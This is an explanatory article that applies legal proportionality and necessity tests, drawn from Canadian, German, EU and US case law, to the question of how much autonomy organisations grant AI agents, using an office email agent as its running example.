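# Necessity and proportionality tests as a gate on deploying autonomous AI agents

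## What does a proportionality test ask, and what is an agent's autonomy?

A proportionality test is a legal test for measures that intrude on people's rights. Judges ask whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would achieve it equally well, and whether the benefit justifies the intrusion that remains. Courts developed the test for police orders and statutes, and European data protection law later required organisations to apply it to their own plans. In principle it could also determine how much an AI agent may do without a person's approval. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, databases or code.

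Suppose an office receives more email from the public than its staff can answer promptly, and wants an agent to help. The agent could draft replies for staff to edit and send, send each reply itself after someone approves it, or send replies without approval. The software can be the same in all three cases, and the office decides how much to let it do.

### The four steps

*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) divides the proportionality test into four steps. A court takes them in order, and a measure that fails any step fails the test.

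At the legitimate aim step, the court checks that the law permits the purpose. Answering the public faster easily qualifies, but the office must word its aim carefully. If the aim is "to answer email without staff", only an agent that sends replies on its own can achieve it, leaving no other designs to compare later. Canadian courts guard against this. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the clause of the Canadian Charter that governs limits on rights, the objective cannot simply describe the means that the legislature chose.

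A measure is suitable if it helps at all to achieve its aim. Grimm (2007), a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, writes in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* that even a slight contribution is enough in German law. One of the few laws to fail required falconers to pass a shooting test, although they hunt with birds, not guns. Letting the agent send replies on its own would be unsuitable if they were so often wrong that people had to write in again, or if the delay arose in another department that the agent could not speed up.

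At the necessity step, also called the least restrictive means test, the court asks whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Here, the office must find out whether replies would be about as fast and as good if a staff member approved each one before it was sent.

The last step is balancing, or proportionality in the strict sense. Suppose approval slows replies so much that the office can clear its backlog only by letting the agent send them alone. The office must still decide whether quicker answers are worth the occasional reply that wrongly tells someone the deadline for a complaint has passed. Grimm shows why courts need this step by imagining a law that lets police shoot a person dead if nothing else will stop that person from destroying property. Without balancing, the law would stand, because protecting property is a legitimate aim, shooting is a suitable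 means, and the law applies only when no milder means would work.

### Both halves of the necessity step

A measure fails the necessity step if any single alternative both intrudes less and achieves the aim about as well.

Stone Sweet and Mathews describe a Prussian case from 1886 that illustrates the whole structure of a proportionality test. The police ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property for public safety. The court held that the order went too far because he could light the post after dark, which would burden him less than removing it and still deal with the danger. If people had kept walking into the lit post, the option of lighting it would not have been a reason to reject the order.

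The same reasoning sorts the alternatives that somebody might hold up against an agent that sends alone:

| Alternative | Intrudes less? | Achieves the aim about as well? | Does sending alone fail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff approve every reply and keep up with the volume | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff approve every reply and the backlog returns | Yes | No | No |
| Another supplier's agent sends alone, with the same access | No | Yes | No |
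| The agent answers questions about opening hours alone, staff approve the rest and keep up | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The German and Canadian tests differ on how closely an alternative must match the chosen measure's effectiveness. In Grimm's formulation of the German test, the alternative must reach the objective "as effectively". The Canadian test is looser. Department of Justice Canada explains that a government need not accept a less effective option, but that an alternative does not have to match the chosen measure to exactly the same degree, so long as it achieves the objective "in a real and substantial manner". If requiring approval delays replies by an hour, letting the agent send them without approval might pass a strict reading of the German wording but would probably fail the Canadian test.

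Grimm also observes that it is usually easy to find out whether a less intrusive means exists, and much harder to find out whether it would work as well. In the office, approval is easy to suggest, but its effectiveness depends on how many emails arrive, how long a proper check takes and how often the checker catches something.

### From police orders to data protection

The proportionality test comes from German police law. In the late eighteenth century "police" covered nearly everything the state did for public welfare and safety, and jurists wanted to limit it. Stone Sweet and Mathews trace the idea to Günther Heinrich von Berg, who wrote that police power may go no further than its own goals require, and to Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794. The code required the police to take the "necessary measures" for public peace, security and order, but for decades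 no court could enforce the limit to what was necessary. Prussia's Higher Administrative Court opened in 1875 and by the 1880s was annulling police measures because milder ones would have been enough. The jurist Fritz Fleiner later expressed the principle as a rule that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons.

After the war, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, BVerfG) applied the test to statutes. The BVerfG's *Apotheken-decision* (1958), or Pharmacy judgment, concerned an act that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and neighbouring pharmacies could bear the competition. The court sorted restrictions on a trade into three levels. Rules about how to practise it interfere least, required qualifications interfere more, and conditions an applicant cannot influence, such as the number of pharmacies nearby, interfere most. A legislature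 may move up a level only if it can show that milder means would very probably fail to avert the danger. An AI agent's autonomy can be sorted into similar levels, from drafting messages to sending them after approval to sending them without approval. An office that followed the 1958 rule would start with drafting and provide evidence to justify each higher level.

The Supreme Court of Canada set out much the same test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986). A statute required courts to presume that anyone in possession of narcotics meant to traffic in them, unless the accused proved otherwise. The judges accepted that curbing the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right, but found it irrational to infer an intention to sell from possession of a small amount, so the presumption failed at suitability, which Canadian courts call rational connection. The court also held that a measure should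 impair a right "as little as possible". Stone Sweet and Mathews find that by the end of the 1990s virtually every effective system of constitutional justice, with the partial exception of the United States, had adopted the main parts of the test.

In the European Union, the test is written into law. Article 52(1) of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012) permits limits on rights only if they are proportionate, necessary, and genuinely serve the general interest or protect the rights of others. Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires organisations to complete a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The DPIA must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing. Rijo (2026) explains in *DPIA*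 that the GDPR replaced a system in which organisations notified regulators in advance with one in which they assess themselves. Unlike the Prussian landowner, whose case was heard by a judge, people whose data an organisation wants to use depend at first on that organisation's assessment of its own plan.

### Cost-benefit analysis and risk thresholds

A proportionality test overlaps with cost-benefit analysis at its last step, balancing, which Grimm calls a cost-benefit analysis. The two differ at the necessity step, as the made-up numbers below illustrate.

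Suppose that letting the agent send replies without approval scores 100 points for prompt replies and 30 for staff time saved, and loses 20 for harm to the people who wrote in, for a total of 110. Requiring approval scores 98 for prompt replies and nothing for staff time, and loses 5 for harm, for a total of 93. A cost-benefit analyst would recommend sending without approval. But that option fails the necessity step, because the office's aim is prompt replies, and requiring approval achieves nearly all of that aim with a quarter of the harm. Staff time would count only if the office had named saving it as an aim. A Canadian government that did so would have a weak case, because the Supreme Court of Canada has traditionally refused to accept cost or administrative convenience alone as a reason for limiting a Charter right.

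A risk threshold permits any deployment whose risk stays below it. If the office tolerates one seriously wrong reply in a thousand, an agent that makes one in two thousand passes, even if requiring approval would catch nearly all of those errors without slowing the work. The necessity step would reject that agent. It can also pass a far more dangerous one if nothing milder works, and then only the balancing step can reject it.

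The GDPR contains both a proportionality test and a risk threshold. Article 35 lists the assessment of necessity and proportionality separately from the assessment of risks. Under Article 36, as Rijo sets out, an organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing if high risk remains after all safeguards. Bringing the risks below that threshold does not show that the organisation needed to process the data in that way.

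### What a deployer grants

A proportionality test can apply to an agent's autonomy only if someone could have chosen a different level of it, because the necessity step compares alternative designs. Recent writing on agents supports the view that autonomy is a choice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, separates capability (how well an agent performs on benchmarks) from autonomy (how far it acts independently of its user). It also finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which blurs the distinction in practice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for governing agents, an assessment of what an agent can do informs but does not determine how much autonomy it is allowed.

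*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has the best-developed scale, with five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator can freely change the agent's work, much as staff edit a draft. An approver steps in when the agent fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. The paper warns that approvers may lose interest and approve without reading. If that happens in an office, the agent is in practice sending its work without review, even if the office's procedures require approval.

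A single level of autonomy is too coarse for a necessity test, because two agents that both wait for approval may be allowed to read very different data. A more useful unit is the *grant of autonomy*, which is what an agent may do without a person's approval. It covers what data the agent may read, what actions it may take, for how long and under what review. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to use and decides the grant. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated finance, describes an agent whose grant was wider than its task. The agent checked customers' identities using tools with broad permissions, because the access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. The audit problem was that the agent could do more than any single check required, although nobody had abused the tools.

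Listing permissions one by one can also understate what an agent can do. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that the old security rule of giving each identity only the permissions it needs is no longer enough, because agents combine and amplify permissions across systems. For example, an agent allowed to read the complaints file and send email can email the file to a stranger.

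A *gate* is a test that a deployer must pass before deployment. A deployer that fails may not deploy the agent as proposed but can revise the proposal. For example, if the office's proposal to let the agent send messages without approval fails, the office can propose an agent that needs approval before sending them.

### Why autonomy can count as an intrusion

The five-level scale describes the user's role, but the user is the office. The agent acts on the people who wrote in, and they have no say in how much autonomy the office grants it. The agent can intrude on them in three ways.

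The test has its firmest legal basis when applied to an agent's access to data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, treats any processing of personal data as a limit on a right, whether the data is collected, stored, used or disclosed (EDPS, 2020). It judges how serious the limit is by how many people it affects, what kind of data it involves and for how long, and whether it allows precise conclusions about private lives. An agent that searches ten years of correspondence to answer one question about a bill does badly on all of these criteria.

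An agent also makes decisions that nobody has reviewed. If it refuses a refund, no person has considered whether the customer's case was unusual. Some of its acts are also hard to undo. The office cannot unsend an email, and a payment or a deleted record may be worse. Review beforehand matters most for these acts, because someone who reads the log the next morning is too late to prevent them.

Giving an agent less autonomy can reduce one kind of intrusion while increasing another. If a staff member has to approve replies, they also read them, and someone who has written about an illness may prefer that fewer people do. Deciding which option is less intrusive therefore means comparing them on each part of the grant, and the comparisons will sometimes favour different options.

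A more basic objection is that the test was developed to restrain the state, while many deployers are private firms with rights of their own. Two recent works on AI use the test to limit restrictions on the technology. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) applies it to online platforms that shut agents out, and *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies it to the evaluations that EU regulators may demand of companies that build AI models. A gate on autonomy reverses the burden by requiring the deployer to justify granting autonomy. A firm could reply that a law imposing such a gate is itself a restriction and has to pass the same test.

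Grimm's account of German law lends some support to that reply. When a statute regulates relations between private parties, both sides have rights, and the German court has found that it cannot resolve such cases at the necessity step, so it decides them by balancing. The EU legislature has already dealt with this difficulty for personal data, because the GDPR requires private companies as well as public bodies to assess necessity. When unreviewed decisions or irreversible acts involve no personal data, the GDPR imposes no such requirement, so the case for a gate has to rest on argument or other law.

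## How do courts decide whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough?

At the necessity step, judges compare the government's measure with an alternative it did not choose. The government can usually describe its own measure in detail, but the alternative may be only a suggestion from the people who object. In a Canadian case about driving licences, the judges assessed such a suggestion themselves and found it would not work well enough. In a European Union case about farm subsidies, the judges struck down a rule because the legislature had not considered less intrusive options.

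### A driving licence without a photograph

Alberta has put photographs on driving licences since 1974. For 29 years it exempted people who objected on religious grounds, and about 450 drivers held licences without a photograph. More than half of them were Hutterites, who live in self-sufficient religious colonies and believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to have their picture taken willingly. In 2003 the province ended the exemption, because it was setting up a facial recognition database and wanted every licence holder in it. The Wilson Colony went to court and won twice. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed those rulings by four votes to three.

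The province aimed to keep the licensing system reliable to minimise identity theft committed through driving licences. Many people accept a licence as proof of identity, so a thief who obtains one in somebody else's name can use it to get credit. To prevent this, the province uses software to check photographs against a database. When someone renews a licence, the software compares the new photograph with the old one. When someone applies for a new licence, it searches all the photographs for the same face under another name. Neither check works for a driver with no photograph in the database.

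The province offered the colony two compromises. Members could carry their licences in a sealed envelope, or carry licences without a photograph as long as their photograph was in the database. The colony refused both because members would still have to be photographed. It proposed licences stamped "Not to be used for identification purposes", with no photograph on the licence or in the database.

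The stamped licence intruded less, so the necessity step depended on whether it would protect the system about as well. The first judge to hear the case thought it would, because an impersonator could do little with it. Chief Justice McLachlin, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, disagreed. She reasoned that the stamp might stop a thief who stole the card, but not someone who assumed the driver's identity and produced a forged document, because officials would have no photograph to check it against. The colony argued that few people would ask for an exemption, so the extra risk would be small. McLachlin replied that the colony was conceding some extra risk, so this argument could not help it at the necessity step.

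After finding no adequate alternative, the majority turned to balancing. It held that members could still follow their beliefs by arranging other transport, and that the burden of doing so did not outweigh the benefit of a more secure licensing system.

Justice Abella argued in dissent that the province had not shown that 29 years of exemptions had harmed the licensing system. About 700,000 Albertans had no driving licence and so were not in the database, and adding about 250 Hutterites would hardly hinder identity thieves. The software could not determine for certain whether two photographs showed the same person, so an investigator had to compare them by eye. Abella thought the damage to a community whose religion requires self-sufficiency was much greater than these benefits. She also doubted that the rule passed the necessity step, because every option the province offered involved the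 act that the Hutterites objected to.

### The aim decided the necessity step

The judges' views of the alternative depended largely on how they worded the aim. In the Alberta Court of Appeal, Justice Conrad took the aim to be road safety, which meant letting police identify drivers at the roadside and catch people a court had banned from driving. A few hundred exempt drivers made little difference to that aim. The province conceded in the Supreme Court that roadside identification alone would not justify limiting religious freedom.

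McLachlin rejected the comparison with 700,000 unlicensed Albertans because the province was trying to protect its licensing system, not to end all identity theft. Exempting 250 Hutterites would add fewer than four people for every 10,000 unlicensed Albertans already missing from the database, but those 250 would be the only licence holders missing from it.

The word "minimise" mattered at least as much. A province that wants only to reduce identity theft can accept a slightly weaker system for the sake of religious freedom, but any exemption adds risk and so conflicts with the aim of minimising it. McLachlin wrote that only a universal photograph could reduce the risk "as much as possible", and no proposal that the colony could accept would have met that standard. Abella objected that a state can easily argue that only its own measure fully achieves its aim.

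McLachlin left the aim alone because judges who weaken it at the necessity step are deciding how much fraud a society should tolerate for the sake of religion, while appearing only to compare methods. She thought they should make that judgment openly, at the balancing step. Justice LeBel, also dissenting, thought separating the two steps was artificial, because judges cannot say which alternatives are good enough until they have decided how far the state ought to pursue its aim. In *An Exemption for Sincere Believers*, a comment on the case, Weinrib also criticises the majority's emphasis on balancing.

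McLachlin's version keeps the steps distinct, but it lets whoever words the aim control the result of the necessity step. If the office that wants an agent to answer its email aims to minimise waiting times, requiring staff approval fails as an alternative even if it adds only an hour. Staff approval may work just as well if the aim is to answer everyone within two working days, in which case an agent that sends replies without approval is unnecessary.

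### How effective is effective enough?

Suppose the photograph rule would prevent 100 frauds a year and the stamped licence 97. The stamped licence would fail a strict standard such as the "at least as well" wording in *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights*. It might well pass the looser Canadian standard, which McLachlin set out in this case. But if the aim is to minimise fraud, the stamped licence fails again, because it allows three frauds a year that the photograph rule would prevent.

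LeBel found the majority inconsistent. It had accepted that an alternative could fall somewhat short of a government's aim, but then treated the province's aim as one that any exemption would defeat. The majority answered that the exemption would compromise the aim significantly rather than slightly, but it had no figure for the loss. LeBel contrasted the ruling with *Charkaoui*, a 2007 case about Canada's use of secret evidence against foreign nationals it considered dangerous. In that case, the same court accepted national security as an aim but still struck down part of the scheme, because other arrangements might have protected confidential information sufficiently.

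EU data protection law has a related uncertainty over "less" and "least" intrusive means. According to *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, a 2025 notice from the Brussels research group LSTS, the GDPR uses both standards. An organisation that relies on its own legitimate interests to process data must consider whether less intrusive means are available, but under the separate data minimisation rule it must use the least intrusive means. Both standards can apply at once to an agent that searches customer records.

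### A rule that failed because nobody had examined the alternatives

EU rules once required member states to name everyone who received money from its two agricultural funds on a public website. The German site listed each recipient's name, location, postcode and annual payments. A farming partnership and a farmer named Hartmut Eifert asked a German court to stop the publication, and that court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Volker und Markus Schecke GbR* (2010), the Court of Justice accepted that taxpayers have an interest in seeing where public money goes, but struck down the rule as it applied to individuals.

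The judges objected that the EU institutions had not weighed less intrusive ways of publishing. The rule treated all recipients alike, regardless of how long or how often they had received aid, or how much. The institutions could have used those differences to limit whom they named, and nothing showed that they had considered doing so before they adopted the rule. The judges were satisfied that less intrusive options could still serve the aim effectively, but they did not try to measure how much transparency a shorter list would lose. They also refused to give transparency automatic priority over the protection of personal data.

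Alberta's regulation might have passed under this approach, since the province had considered and offered two milder versions. The farm rule might also have passed under the Canadian majority's reasoning if the EU had defined its aim as maximum transparency, because a list with fewer names is less transparent.

A court can establish that an authority ignored an alternative much more easily than it can establish that the alternative would have worked. Judges can look for evidence of the oversight in documents from the time. But a ruling that the authority failed to consider an alternative may give people less protection, because the authority can reintroduce the same measure with a better record of the options it rejected.

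### Safeguards in place of alternatives

The European Court of Human Rights has moved back and forth between these approaches. In *Don't use a sledgehammer to crack a nut*, Brems and Lavrysen (2015) analysed its case law up to 2013 and found that the court sometimes required authorities to adopt a less restrictive measure and sometimes only to consider one. Two judgments from 2012 seemed to settle on the stricter requirement. In one, the court held that authorities must establish that no less harmful measure would achieve the same aim.

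The question was still open when Lavrysen (2018) examined two later cases in *On sledgehammers and nutcrackers*. In the first, Turkish security forces had killed the applicants' children. The parents asked to bury them in the city of Siirt and, when the governor refused, in the city of Batman. Officials refused that too and buried the bodies at night in a third town, without the parents or a religious ceremony. The court repeated the strict rule that no less harmful alternative may exist, but it found a violation on a different ground, that the authorities had not properly considered any alternative. They could have allowed the burial in Batman, or delayed it until security was in place and let close family attend.

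Judge Lemmens agreed with the outcome but not with the strict rule. Read literally, the rule would permit a government only the least restrictive measure, removing the discretion that the Convention normally allows. Lemmens preferred to treat the failure to choose a milder measure as one factor among others. But for a measure this extreme, the failure even to consider alternatives was enough for a violation.

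In the second case, a trade union wanted to protest beside the road to Budapest airport. It expected 50 to 100 people, who would stay off the traffic lanes, but the police banned the event. The majority found a violation because the police had not looked for arrangements that would let the protest go ahead. Three judges dissented in part, pointing out that the police had suggested another location.

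So the judges disagreed even about whether the police had considered alternatives. Lavrysen explains that such a check is hard to keep purely procedural. If judges accept any sign that an authority considered alternatives, the authority can satisfy them with a formality. But to decide whether it considered them seriously, judges have to form their own view of how good the alternatives were.

Kleinlein's *Procedural Approach of the European Court of Human Rights* places such rulings in a wider "procedural turn" that several scholars have identified. In these cases the court looks for safeguards in how national authorities reached their decision. It asks whether they gave reasons and whether a national court examined them, and may never decide which measure would have worked best.

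### Who has to prove it, and when judges defer

In all these courts, the authority has to justify its measure. In Canada, a law may fail if the government cannot explain why it did not choose a significantly less intrusive and equally effective option. Objectors usually suggest the alternative, as the Hutterites did, but they do not have to prove that it works. Judges can also suggest alternatives themselves, as they did in the farm subsidy and burial cases.

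Deference lightens the authority's burden. McLachlin explained that Canadian courts allow more leeway when a legislature regulates a complex social problem than when a criminal law threatens someone's liberty. A regulation is upheld if it falls within a range of reasonable alternatives, even if a judge can think of a better one. Alberta also didn't have to prove that its rule would reduce fraud. It needed only reason and evidence suggesting a benefit, because legislatures could pass few laws if they had to wait for proof. The province relied on a sworn statement from the head of its special investigations unit. According to Abella, this official described only one problem with an exemption, and it involved a man whose application the province had turned down.

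The same court can be far more demanding. In *RJR-MacDonald*, a 1995 tobacco advertising case, it rejected a complete ban because the government had not shown that only a complete ban would achieve its goal. Abella thought the photograph rule was just as absolute for the Hutterites and should be reviewed just as strictly.

McLachlin gave two main reasons for deferring to legislatures. Elected legislatures have the primary responsibility for difficult public choices, and they may be better placed than courts to choose among the options. Only the second reason can apply to a private company that deploys an AI agent. The company knows its own operations better than a judge does, but it has no democratic mandate and may profit from the more intrusive design. A gate on autonomy would therefore need stricter review than the Alberta regulation received, at least when a company deploys the agent.

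### How often laws fail

The largest of these counts comes from the United States, where courts apply "strict scrutiny" to laws that burden certain core rights. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts also describe narrow tailoring as a requirement to use the least restrictive alternative. Since 1972, American lawyers have repeated Gerald Gunther's remark that this test is "strict" in theory and fatal in fact. Winkler (2006) checked this claim in *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact*.

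Winkler searched a legal database for federal court decisions from 1990 to 2003 that mentioned strict scrutiny or similar phrases, and found more than 4,000. Of these, Winkler kept the 459 published, final rulings in which a court had actually applied the test. Courts upheld the law in 137 of them, or 30 percent.

| Right at stake | Rulings | Share of laws upheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religious liberty | 73 | 59% |
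| Freedom of association | 33 | 33% |
| Freedom from discrimination on grounds such as race | 85 | 27% |
| Other fundamental rights, such as voting | 46 | 24% |
| Free speech | 222 | 22% |
| All | 459 | 30% |

Religious liberty cases had an unusually high survival rate, and without them the overall rate falls to 24 percent. Survival also depended heavily on which institution made the rule. Courts upheld 74 percent of the 27 prison policies in the sample and 49 percent of the 43 laws from Congress. Winkler reports rates of 29 percent for state governments and 17 percent for local governments. The formal test was the same throughout, so the pattern suggests that judges defer to some institutions much more than to others, although the kinds of law also differed. Over time, the survival rate fell from 40 percent in the early 1990s to 20 percent in the early 2000s.

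Some laws fail strict scrutiny because the court does not find their purpose compelling. Winkler's overall figure includes these failures, so the rates do not measure how often a less restrictive alternative defeats a law. The sample also leaves out unpublished rulings, which Winkler expects to include a higher share of surviving laws, and it cannot include disputes that people settled or never brought. The count does show that a strict test need not amount to a ban, although a government defending a law under strict scrutiny usually loses.

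Canadian and German courts seem to differ in which step usually decides a case. The Canadian scholar Peter Hogg, whom McLachlin cites in the Hutterian case, could not find any case decided by balancing and thought the real dispute was over necessity. Grimm finds that balancing matters much more in Germany. *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment* (Petersen, 2014) traces the rise of balancing in the German court's decisions and disputes the common charge that judges use it to give themselves power.

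Petersen's *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (2017) extends the inquiry to Canada and South Africa. The test gives judges considerable discretion, but institutional constraints in all three countries keep them from using it for judicial activism. Petersen's *Do Constitutional Courts Use Balancing to Promote Judicial Activism?* describes judges as checking whether laws are rational, which corrects failures of the political process. The Alberta ruling fits this description, since the majority questioned the province's reasoning but did not replace its policy.

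The difference between Canada and Germany matters for a gate on autonomous agents. If most proposals pass the necessity step because nobody can show that an alternative works equally well, the deployer has to decide by balancing benefits and harms that have no common unit.

### Alternatives that nobody has tried

In the Alberta case, 29 years of exemptions gave the judges only limited evidence about the alternative, because the province had no facial recognition database for most of that time. Nobody had tried running the database with exemptions, so nobody knew how often thieves would exploit the gap. The clean record that impressed Abella could mean that the exempt licences caused no fraud, or that the older system had no good way of detecting it. McLachlin admitted that the extra risk was hard to quantify and relied instead on how the database worked.

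Judges can test that kind of reasoning by asking exactly how an alternative would fail and whether the same weakness already exists elsewhere in the system, as Abella did when she pointed to the 700,000 Albertans without driver's licences. They can also look at what other jurisdictions do. Other Canadian provinces did not yet require a photograph on every licence, and McLachlin conceded that this arguably weakened Alberta's claim that it needed to.

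Judges can assess a less intrusive alternative more confidently when it already exists as a product. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny*, the US Supreme Court ruled in 2004 against a law that made it illegal to post commercial material online that was harmful to minors. Protecting children was a compelling aim, but filtering software would restrict speech less. Parents could already install such software, although the court still had to judge how well it would work across the country.

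A court cannot determine from argument alone how much less effective an untried alternative would be. That depends on how people respond to it, and courts deciding constitutional cases do not normally test alternatives. Abella would have suspended the ruling for a year to let Alberta write a new rule. The province could have used that time to look for a better design, but it would not have been required to test one.

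When the evidence doesn't settle whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, the result depends on who bears the risk of that uncertainty. The Canadian majority let the province act on a plausible danger, so the Hutterites bore the risk. In the farm subsidy case, the EU institutions bore it because they had not examined the alternatives before requiring member states to publish people's names. Unlike either court, the office with the email agent can test the less intrusive measure by requiring approval for a month and counting how many replies are late.

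## What have courts said about systems that act or learn without human review?

In Alberta, software suggested which photographs might show the same face, and an investigator compared them by eye. Courts in Luxembourg, Germany, the Netherlands and England have since ruled on similar government systems, in which software picks people out and officials decide what to do about them. None of the five rulings concerns an AI agent, but two deal directly with how much software may do before a person looks at the result.

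### Air passengers and the check on every match

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send governments the booking records of everyone who flies into or out of the EU. Before the passengers arrive or depart, a passenger information unit in each member state uses software to look for people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. The software compares the records with databases and with criteria officials have set in advance. Staff then review each match and decide whether to tell the police or another authority. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022).

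The judges found the intrusion serious, largely because of the data. The system covered all passengers, including those under no suspicion, and booking records taken together can reveal a person's travel habits, relationships, finances, diet and health. Governments kept the records for five years, so anyone who flew more than once every five years might never leave the database.

The software was also usually wrong about the people it flagged. When staff reviewed the matches from 2018 and 2019, they found that at least five out of six were incorrect. Staff can clear a wrongly flagged passenger only after looking closely at that person's records.

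The judges held that the system was suitable despite this error rate, because it had already helped to identify some passengers who posed a risk. But they added that its suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly. So the reviewers were part of the reason the system worked at all, as well as a protection for passengers. A government that removed them would have to defend the suitability of software that is wrong about most of the people it flags.

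The court also required that reviewers have clear and objective criteria for judging whether a match is sound and whether the software discriminates. Reviewers must document their reviews and may not pass on a match that gives no grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software reach different conclusions, the authorities that receive the match must prefer the reviewer's. They may not base any decision that significantly affects a person on the automated result alone.

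The directive allows passenger information units to use only "pre-determined" criteria. The judges held that this word rules out machine learning that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. They were also concerned that nobody might be able to tell why such a system had flagged someone. Human review could then become pointless, and the passenger might have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

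Read literally, the ban doesn't cover a model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged, because that model can't change its own criteria. But such a model can be as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so a government that used one might comply with the wording and still face the court's objection about opacity.

The court upheld the directive, but only by reading it restrictively. Passenger information units may compare records only with databases of people or objects sought or under alert. A country may screen all flights within the EU only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise, it must limit screening to particular routes or airports. It may not keep every passenger's data for five years regardless of risk. Unlike the human check and the bar on self-learning, which address the use of machines, these limits concern the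 data and would make as much sense if clerks did the matching by hand.

For flights to and from other parts of the world, the judges rejected the less intrusive alternative of screening only some categories of passenger, because it would make the checks easy to avoid and defeat the aim of finding people nobody yet suspected.

### How the method of analysis adds to the intrusion

In *Automated data analysis* (2023), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held unconstitutional two state laws, in Hesse and Hamburg, that let police use automated analysis of stored data as a precaution against serious crime, before any specific danger had emerged. Hesse had bought the Gotham data analysis platform from the American company Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The platform linked previously separate police databases. About 2,100 people had access to it, and police used it in around 14,000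 cases a year. Hamburg had not yet used its power.

The databases held data on crime victims, witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people who had been in traffic accidents. At the hearing, Hesse's interior ministry argued that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because being recorded by the police made a person involved.

The judges dealt with necessity in one sentence, finding that the software could produce relevant leads that no less intrusive means would produce as effectively. The laws failed at the balancing step, where the judges had to decide how serious the intrusion was. They held that the seriousness depends on the type and amount of data and on the permitted method of analysis.

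The least intrusive method is a simple cross-check, in which an officer enters someone's details and the software looks for them in other files. A cross-check with more steps is more intrusive, but the law can reduce the intrusion by limiting how many pre-programmed steps the software may take before a person has to intervene. A search is also more intrusive when it does not start from a known fact, and the software instead looks for statistical oddities and automatically links them to other data. The intrusion is particularly serious when the software assesses how dangerous an individual is.

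The German court had much the same concerns about self-learning systems as the EU court. Such systems can refine police profiles or create new ones, and officials may find it hard to check the results. The German court did not rule out all police use of these systems, but it required special procedural safeguards. A statute that permits data analysis before there is an identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems and set basic limits on the degree of automation.

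Automation matters in this reasoning because it removes a limit on how much data the police can get through. The older German rules on reusing police data date from a time when people did most of the reading, and officers could only read so much. The court therefore treated some automation leniently. If the software reveals no more about people than officers could realistically have found out more slowly, the ordinary rules on reusing data may be enough protection. Speed can even reduce the intrusion, because the software takes only seconds to pass over people who don't match, and the police take no further action against them.

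The same comparison applies to the office that wants an agent to answer its email. An agent that looks up the account a customer asked about does what a clerk would have done. If it also compares ten years of letters from all customers to predict who is likely to complain, it produces information the clerks never had time to produce. This makes the intrusion greater, even though the office already had the letters.

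Both states argued that their police did much less than the laws allowed. Hamburg had replaced "analysis" with "interpretation" in its law to signal that self-learning software would not evaluate the data. The judges saw no significant difference between the two. They assessed the intrusion by what the law permitted, even if the police had no plans to use the full power and the technology for doing so didn't exist yet.

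This rule also suits a grant of autonomy, which defines what an agent *may* do. An office that gives an agent access to every mailbox cannot call the intrusion small just because it expects the agent to open only a few. The case for the rule is arguably stronger here than it was for the police, because a police force can order its officers to use a power sparingly and discipline those who don't, while the office can only predict which of its permissions the agent will use.

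The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. The police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger people's lives or the security of the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and could not include data from phone tapping, home surveillance or similarly serious intrusions. None of these conditions restricted the software's method. Because the laws left both data and method almost unlimited, the judges did not have to decide whether an unrestricted method alone would have made the laws unconstitutional.

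GFF, the civil rights organisation that brought the 2023 case, lists two more constitutional complaints as pending, against the rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

### A fraud detector that outsiders could not check

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to look for benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies could ask a minister to link their files on people's work, fines, taxes, property and housing. SyRI then produced risk reports on people or companies that seemed worth investigating. The authorities could use a report for up to two years. They did not notify the people concerned, who could find out only by asking.

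For example, in an earlier Dutch data-linking project in 2005, officials compared water companies' consumption figures with other records to check the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities.

In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court found that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, because the use of SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

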